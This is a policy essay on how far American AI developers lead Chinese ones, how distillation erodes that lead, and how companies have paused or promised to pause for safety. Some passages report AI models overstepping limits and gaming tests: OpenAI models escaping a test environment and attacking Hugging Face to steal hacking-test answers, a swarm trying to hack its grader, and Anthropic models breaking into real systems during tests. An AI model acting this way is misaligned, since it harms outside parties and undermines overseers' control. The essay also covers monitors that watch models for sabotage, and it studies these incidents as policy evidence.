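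| Company | Period | Main targets | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | R1 and V3, especially reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and many others | Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen models, including programming and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2, including reasoning and programming |
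| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and the GPT-5 family | Step 4, for programming and working as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The companies bought access through resellers and shared paid accounts, which hid their identities and got around regional restrictions. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

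The agencies say distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, but don't say by how many months or dollars. They dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Some details of the advisory are doubtful. Its list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the government directed them.

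China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited self-reliance for the country's AI (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry answered none of the specific allegations.

Chinese documents give some independent support to the claim that Chinese developers train on American models' output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The American companies had complained earlier. In February, according to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts.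 It is much harder to establish how much this helped the Chinese developers.

### Where a lead comes from

A leader may have more chips than its rivals, better methods that it keeps secret, weights nobody else can copy, and unreleased models. Distillation affects each of these differently.

| Source of the lead | Does distillation erode it? | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | Partly, because the rival needs less computing power to reach the same ability | Export controls and limits on renting chips abroad |
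| Secret methods | Partly, because answers can reveal something about how a model was trained | Vetting staff and dividing up secrets |
| Guarded weights | It passes on some of the model's abilities but not the weights | Security against theft |
| Unreleased models | No, unless the rival gets access | Withholding the model, and security against theft |

Only the last three depend on the developer's own precautions. Even the strictest security level, SL5, does not stop distillation from a model that anyone can pay to use, because customers must be able to receive its answers. Brundage's plan for protecting weights lets customers' questions and answers through and blocks everything else, so it leaves this route open. A rival also doesn't need much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that about 4 billion tokens, or roughly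 16 gigabytes of text, were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. A frontier model's weights take up a few terabytes. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

The Epoch essay considers how a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power might keep up. It could invent better methods faster than the leader, but the leader also has excellent researchers and can run more experiments. It could also copy the leader's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release without stealing anything. But leaders copy from followers too, and a new training run takes months. Distillation helps followers most, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it.

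The evidence for that guess is patchy. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 72% for R1 itself, while one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. The savings also varied widely from test to test. Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. A company also still needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning.

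We can convert the guess into months using the growth rates RAND reports, about fivefold a year for computing power and threefold for methods. Together they multiply a developer's effective computing power by 15 each year. A rival that grows at those rates but has a tenth of the leader's chips is about ten months behind. If "several times" means three to five, distillation shortens that lag by five to seven months, leaving the rival three to five months behind.

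Model weights are the product of the leader's chips and methods, so guarding them does not add further months to this total. A rival who stole the weights would get the benefit of both at once. Stronger protection would reduce the chance of losing the lead that remains after distillation, but it would not have made today's lead any longer unless someone has already stolen a frontier model.

### How long is the lead in 2026?

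Estimates put the best Chinese or open-weight models one to ten months behind the best American models. Most are estimates of how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, all chosen before it saw the results. It estimated each model's general ability with a method that accounts for the difficulty of the questions. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had reported, it looked only two months behind. CAISI's suite included tests that were not public, so developers could not easily have prepared for them.

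*How far behind are open models?* finds a similar difference across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models, the kind that most leading Chinese companies release, trail closed models by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, which uses an Epoch AI index of general ability, gives an average lag of four months, or six with a stricter definition of catching up.

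The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) looked only at hacking and found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The gap was larger on long attacks than on narrow tasks.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, produced the widest disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The second index gives more weight to short programming tasks and work as an agent, and K3 is especially good at both. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimates that the overall gap is at least four months and probably six. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the quality of K3's initial training about eight months behind. Mowshowitz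 thinks its later training is closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the lead averaged six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |
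| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, overall judgment | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Chhabra, in Seth | Leading American and Chinese models | 6 to 9 |

A gap of four to eight months is a reasonable estimate from these figures for released models. The very short gap comes from an index that suits K3, and the longer ones come mostly from broader tests or tests that companies had not seen. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record, but this doesn't show how many months China needs to close it.

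For someone deciding whether to slow down, a better measure is how long a rival will need to match the leader's present model. scaling01 also estimated this for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. If Moonshot kept improving at the same rate, it would match the model's score on Epoch AI's index in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of 7 to 10.6 months. A trend line for all the leading Chinese companies gave 11 months. These forecasts are longer than the backward-looking gap because American models had recently been improving faster.

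Restrictions on China's access to chips may lengthen the lead further, though this would not come from protecting model weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. The next day, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lead at up to nine months.

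### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic wants the lead to be larger. Chhabra said at the Aspen Security Forum that the United States could have been 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. He said that virtually all the leading Chinese companies were doing it, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them. Anthropic was also calling for tighter export controls.

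If he is right, distillation has cut the United States' lead by six to nine months, about half of what it would have been. Epoch AI's guess implies a similar figure, five to seven months, but both numbers are uncertain. Chhabra was estimating what the lead would have been without distillation, which nobody can observe, and Anthropic competes with the companies he was accusing.

In the quoted remarks, Chhabra described how American companies lost part of their lead and said Chinese companies were taking the models' most valuable intellectual property. He didn't say how Anthropic would use a longer lead. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued separately in 2026 for pacing, but a developer could use the same extra months to earn more money or move further ahead. Chhabra's figures are therefore relevant to link 1 of the argument for security (that it preserves the lead) but give no evidence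 for link 4 (that the leader spends the lead on safety).

Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that if the best closed models turned out to be safe while open-weight ones were dangerous, developers could use a six-month lead to have their models warn people and help prepare defenses. This would require the closed models to be aligned, which he says nobody yet knows how to achieve.

### Would withholding the best models help?

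To keep the months of lead it would lose to distillation, a developer could stop selling its best model. Anthropic briefly did something similar. According to scaling01, Anthropic staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, and the company announced the model for selected partners on April 7. Fable 5, probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos, reached the public on June 9, so ordinary customers had no model of this kind to query for the first three and a half months.

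Moonshot then had only 37 days to use Fable 5 before announcing K3, unless it had gained access earlier. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, so Fable 5's answers could probably have affected only the last stage of K3's training. A longer delay before Fable 5's release would have left Moonshot to rely on older Claude models.

A developer that withholds a model loses customers and the income that pays for chips. Fewer outsiders can then examine the best AI, which worried tlevin when calling for transparency alongside security. One developer also can't prevent distillation by withholding its model alone, because the six Chinese companies used models from at least four American companies. If Anthropic stopped selling its best model, they could turn to OpenAI's.

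Developers could instead withhold particular abilities. Fable 5 refuses many requests for help with hacking, and K3 is much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

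The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that these results support the distillation allegations. K3 may have learned from the answers Claude gave and missed the abilities Claude refused to demonstrate. But security testers whom Mowshowitz quotes also suspected that K3 was worse at difficult reasoning, which long attacks need. If refusals do limit what rivals can learn, they protect only the abilities that a developer is willing to withhold from most of its customers.

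The NSA, CISA and FBI would rather companies keep selling access to their models. They advise companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them, and give subtly worse answers to suspected distillers. SecureWorld points out that a company might also give worse answers to honest customers who ask many questions, and that competitors have no established way to share what they know. A filter would also have to catch most of the distillers' traffic, since a rival needs comparatively little data.

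### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

Greenblatt and Larsen argue that the United States would lose little by slowing down if China advances mainly by theft, and the same could apply to distillation. The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. The day the advisory came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, that objection largely disappears, although he was not arguing for a slowdown.

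mtslive, in *America First*, makes this argument and suggests that slowing American models might slow AI everywhere without a treaty. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, would likewise ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide China's capability into what it could produce with its own chips, talent and data, and what it gets from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, spying and returning researchers as well as distillation, and a slowdown would not affect all of these equally.

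The American part is difficult to measure. The mtslive essay relies on a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, who was explaining why K3's benchmark scores were unusually high. He attributed 15% of the extra gain in scores, not 15% of K3's ability, to distilling Claude.

| Leech's explanation of the extra gain | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, and shallow generalization | 20% |
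| Cheating and exploiting flaws in how tests are scored | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Broader improvements in ability | 10% |
| Innovations that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |

He attributes only 3 of the 15 points to imitating Claude's answers, and the other 12 to using frontier models to grade or select training data that Moonshot produced itself. A grader is most useful when it is better than the model it grades, so this kind of help should shrink as the follower catches up.

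Leech called these numbers a guess and gave no calculation. The gain he was explaining may also be small, because K3's provisional score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, according to Mowshowitz. That trend could depend heavily on American models. The estimate therefore does little to help predict what would happen to Chinese progress during an American slowdown.

Others doubt the dependence is very strong. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese companies advance simply by distilling American models. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to their progress but falls far short of explaining all of it. He still expects that moving from following to leading would be difficult and expensive for China, and would take a while even if the United States paused completely.

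Chhabra's figures imply a higher share than 15%. About 20 months passed between late 2024 and his remarks. If Chinese companies made roughly 20 months of progress in that time, and six to nine of those months came from distillation, then distillation supplied 30% to 45% of the total. Assuming a true share of 40% and an American lead of eight months, the table shows the lead after a year in which American developers work at either full or half speed.

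| Chinese followers | Americans at full speed | Americans at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Need nothing from American models | 8 months | 2 months |
| Get 40% of their progress from them, and the models are public | 8 months | 4.4 months |
| Same dependence, but Americans withhold new models | 12.8 months | 6.8 months |

With public models, a year at half speed shortens the lead by 3.6 months instead of six. If the share were only 15%, the lead would shrink by 5.1 months. Withholding the models gives the longest lead at either speed, but a year at half speed then leaves the lead a full six months shorter than a year at full speed would, because followers without access don't slow down when the leader does. American developers that withhold their models could still run at 60% of full speed without their lead shrinking.

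These calculations assume that followers slow down as soon as American developers do, but followers could keep learning from models that are already public. A company six months behind still has much to learn from today's best American models, and American developers can't take back answers it has already collected. Followers might therefore slow down only later, so a short pause might use up almost as much of the lead as it would against an independent rival. A developer planning to slow down could reduce this problem by withholding its new models first, if its American competitors did the same.

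## What leading companies did with their leads, 2022 to August 2026

AI companies have delayed or restricted several models since 2022 and given safety as the reason. Withholding a new model protects a company's lead without using it up. To test link 4, the claim that a leader will use its lead for safety, we have to check whether each company also slowed work on its next model.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead and has just finished a model. If it keeps the model from the public for three months while its researchers use it, it will still be six months ahead, or further ahead if rivals would have distilled the model. If it stops development for three months instead, its lead falls to three months. Delaying the release can still make the world safer, because testers have longer to look for problems and other people can prepare for what the model can do. But it does little to prevent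 accidents inside the company, whose researchers can keep building something more dangerous at full speed.

### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude commercially in March 2023, by which time the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

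Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said on a podcast that an early release could have pushed other companies to rush out models without proper safety checks. NDTV reports that Anthropic lost its market lead by holding back. OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, and the rush that followed was much like the one Amodei had wanted to avoid. Anthropic's restraint delayed that rush by less than a year, if at all.

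The dates suggest that Anthropic was six to nine months ahead. But they compare an internal Anthropic model with a product OpenAI was already selling, and OpenAI presumably had better models that it hadn't released.

This is the best example of a company giving up an advantage because it feared a race, but the advantage it gave up was customers. Anthropic didn't report slowing its training, and it argued in the same essay that safety researchers need the most advanced models and that too much caution would leave them far behind.

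### A week's delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, his staff offered to work through the night and finish the extra tests in 72 hours, but Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

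Amodei called the delay "painful" because competitors were rushing to release their own models. Anthropic was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. It had no obvious lead to use up, so it deserves some credit for waiting. But the delay held up a release and not the company's research. The pause in the nine-month example of Greenblatt's Plan C would last about 20 times as long.

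### Three weeks' head start for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to its partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits for the model, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that it was also giving $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

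The purpose was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By April 30 the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking, and anyone could already use GPT-5.5 (Willison, 2026), so the partners' head start was at most 23 days. The institute also thought that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a competitor can reach the same ability without trying to, and withholding a model gives defenders only as much time as the nearest competitor needs to catch up.

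Against Chinese companies the lead was much longer, at more than eight months by the forecast for Moonshot.

Anthropic did not visibly use either lead to slow down. Its staff used the model for six weeks before the announcement, and the company released a successor in two forms nine weeks after it. Anthropic says Fable 5, the public form, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went only to trusted partners. This looks like a sensible way to restrict a dangerous ability.

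Amodei treats Mythos Preview as proof that AI has become a matter of national security. In the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks for a law that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block a release if the risks were unacceptable. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, but that it is too early for them. The law he wants now would mostly control releases and leave companies free to keep developing models.

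### OpenAI slows its training

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, another unreleased model. Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs.

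OpenAI then slowed its own research, which no company did in the other three episodes. It described the measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Many experiments with Astra also waited until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first. The company reported great cost and delays to its research.

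The evidence best fits a lead of four to eight months over Chinese companies, and OpenAI's two-week pause equals 6% to 12% of that. The pause probably used up less of the lead, because OpenAI stopped only one kind of training. Delaying the large run could use up more, since the company gave no date for starting it. But OpenAI's nearest rival was Anthropic, and outsiders couldn't tell which of the two was ahead, so OpenAI may have had no lead when it slowed down.

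The monitoring that OpenAI introduced could slow its research more than the pause. Other AI systems now watch its models for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards, and staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, so a developer with a fixed number of chips would get about a sixth less work out of them. If all of its research ran under such monitoring, and progress were proportional to computing power, the developer would lose two months of progress a year, about four times as much as in a two-week pause. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so its loss is smaller, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

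OpenAI also used some of the delay to strengthen protection of the model weights and tighten limits on network access. In this case, the security measures made the AI safer too, because the most important intrusion risk for OpenAI to contain came from its own model.

Critics thought OpenAI had acted late. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several in July who believed that the models in the Hugging Face attack had already reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported this, but he conceded that the wording leaves room for dispute, because a model at that level has to be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI promised a full review but didn't tell Nolan whether the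 models had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI said it had immediately stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this access case by case. It told reporters that the August measures were part of a broader tightening and not just a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Axios did not report a similar pause at Anthropic.

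### How representative are these cases?

Almost everything known about these episodes comes from the companies involved. Companies have good reason to publicize a delay made for safety, but they usually keep quiet about hurrying a launch to beat a competitor. In April 2025, for instance, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The reported change had no specific date or announcement, but it could have affected every later model.

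The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a company may hide a slowdown from its investors and competitors, and ongoing work such as monitoring attracts less attention than a pause. All four cases come from two companies, so they provide very little evidence about Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

None of these episodes closely matches the case that the argument for security describes, in which a developer has a long lead, knows it, and can keep others from stealing it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the spring of 2026 lasted weeks by the only public measure. A company with a secure lead of a year might behave better. Still, Anthropic did not slow down in the spring, when it was ahead, whereas OpenAI did slow down in August. That is the opposite of what we would expect if having a lead made companies cautious. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but an accident seems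 to have influenced OpenAI more than any lead did.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

Companies have also written down what they would do in future. The most unusual promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

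This promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it could never make OpenAI use up a lead of its own, but it could lengthen another company's lead. If OpenAI were one month behind the leader and the next company were five months behind the leader, OpenAI's withdrawal would increase the leader's margin from one month to five. In the 2013 race model, that would allow the leader five times as much safety, up to the maximum.

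The promise still exists in writing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the new company would publish the charter. 80,000 Hours' interview *OpenAI* lists the commitment to stop and assist among the things the restructuring preserved.

In the newer *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) leaves out the charter's promise. He expects instead that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That could apply whether OpenAI is ahead or behind, and it sounds more like a joint pause than OpenAI conceding to a rival, though Altman doesn't commit to it as the charter commits to its promise.

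OpenAI would probably never act on the older promise. In his 2026 essay, Amodei writes that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if current trends hold for another year or two. If OpenAI believed that of Anthropic, the charter's condition on timing would be met. But OpenAI would also have to accept that Anthropic was closer to the goal and shared its values, and the charter names nobody else to decide. A company that wants to keep competing can conclude that it is ahead or that its rival isn't careful enough.

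### Anthropic's promise to pause

For more than two years, the best-known promise to slow development was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause both development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

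The company had narrowed some of the safeguards before it changed the promise. In October 2024 it dropped protection against distillation from its requirements for less dangerous models. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop. It reasoned that the dangers at that level came mainly from large numbers of people misusing the model, not from theft. That may be right about biological weapons, but in *AI 2027* China steals Agent-2 through a well-placed insider.

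On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause alone. Its staff began using Mythos Preview the same day, which may be a coincidence. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had been slow to act and had turned their attention to competitiveness. And a company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements, such as RAND's SL5, by itself. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

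Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
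| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To delay development and release until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first row is close to a written version of link 4. It also partly shows what Anthropic would do with the longer lead that its policy head, Tarun Chhabra, was asking for that same month. But a lead over China wouldn't be enough for the promise to apply, because OpenAI is a competitor too. If OpenAI stayed as close as it was in April, the promise would never apply. Anthropic also judges for itself what counts as clear evidence and as a significant lead.

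The promise also starts late, because it applies only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace. A model wouldn't meet it if AI made research twice as fast but other sources of progress declined enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

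The table includes no close race against a careless competitor, which is when people worry most about racing. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases but doesn't commit to it. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research.

That argument is reasonable for a company with no lead, but the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on the company's judgment under pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that no developer has yet had to pause alone while others went ahead, so it gave up the promise before ever having to pause alone to keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI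 company's safety promises are worth much.

### The conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would be adequate. Read literally, OpenAI could end the halt by writing those standards down, although the separate rule on development would still require it to apply them.

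In August OpenAI continued the Astra work that met the new security requirements, so the halt was only partial. Whether it kept its promise depends on how one reads its preliminary finding, which was only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

The threshold for AI that improves itself is even harder to use. One version is met only after AI has produced new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is too late, because three months at that speed would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace before the halt began. It proposes that OpenAI stop when its AI can complete half of the tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body.

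The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Critics objected to this clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The conditions are stricter than their short quotation of it suggests, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Despite the clause, OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026 without waiting for other developers.

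AI Lab Watch found that Google DeepMind's policy similarly leaves room for weaker safeguards. Semafor reported that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

Promises that depend on what rivals do work only if companies can see how careful their rivals are, and strong security makes that harder. Anthropic tries to address this by publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, with sensitive details removed. Until July it also had to show the complete version to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it has to show that version to only 200 employees, because it wants to keep secret some of the information that matters most for judging the risk.

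## The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down, which he called pacing the frontier. By that evening, the leaders of three competing American developers had publicly agreed with him. Companies' earlier promises had let each company judge for itself whether its rivals' behavior justified a delay. Their leaders were now talking about slowing down together, and Amodei tied how much they should slow down to America's lead over China.

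### What set off the proposals

Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. The post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

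In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two other reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause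 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents, and he asked every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a statement asking for the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). As with OpenAI's pause in August, the immediate cause was alarm about the technology, rather than a company discovering that it was far enough ahead to relax.

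### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an independent team, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because competition law may forbid it.
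3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, and work out how to verify them.

Only the last two steps would directly slow anyone down. The evaluators would make it possible to check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that each team would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR had much less access earlier in the year.

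Evaluators might also give rivals some of the reassurance that Habryka hoped they could get from seeing each other's models. An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without giving anyone a copy of the weights. But evaluators would add a few more insiders whom a spy could bribe or threaten, and the arrangement would reassure Beijing only if it trusted an American nonprofit's reports.

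For the global step, Amodei describes several possible agreements. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

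### What would an extra year or two buy?

Amodei did not support slowing down in 2023, when others called for a pause, because he thought researchers could have done little with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, so there was hardly anything dangerous to study. Current models do both, which gives researchers real failures to learn from. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to improve alignment.

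Greenblatt and Larsen reason similarly when they advise a company to save its pause until its models can help with the research. But Amodei wants considerably more time than they assume in Plan C, where a company has at most a year of lead. His claim is also a judgment by someone who runs an AI company, and nobody has measured how much safer a year of alignment work would make a model. It is still useful evidence about link 5 (that the time bought lowers the risk), because he previously thought extra time was nearly worthless and changed his mind when the models changed.

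### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei wrote that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed down more than that, he warned, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Those projects would run the same alignment risks, and if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

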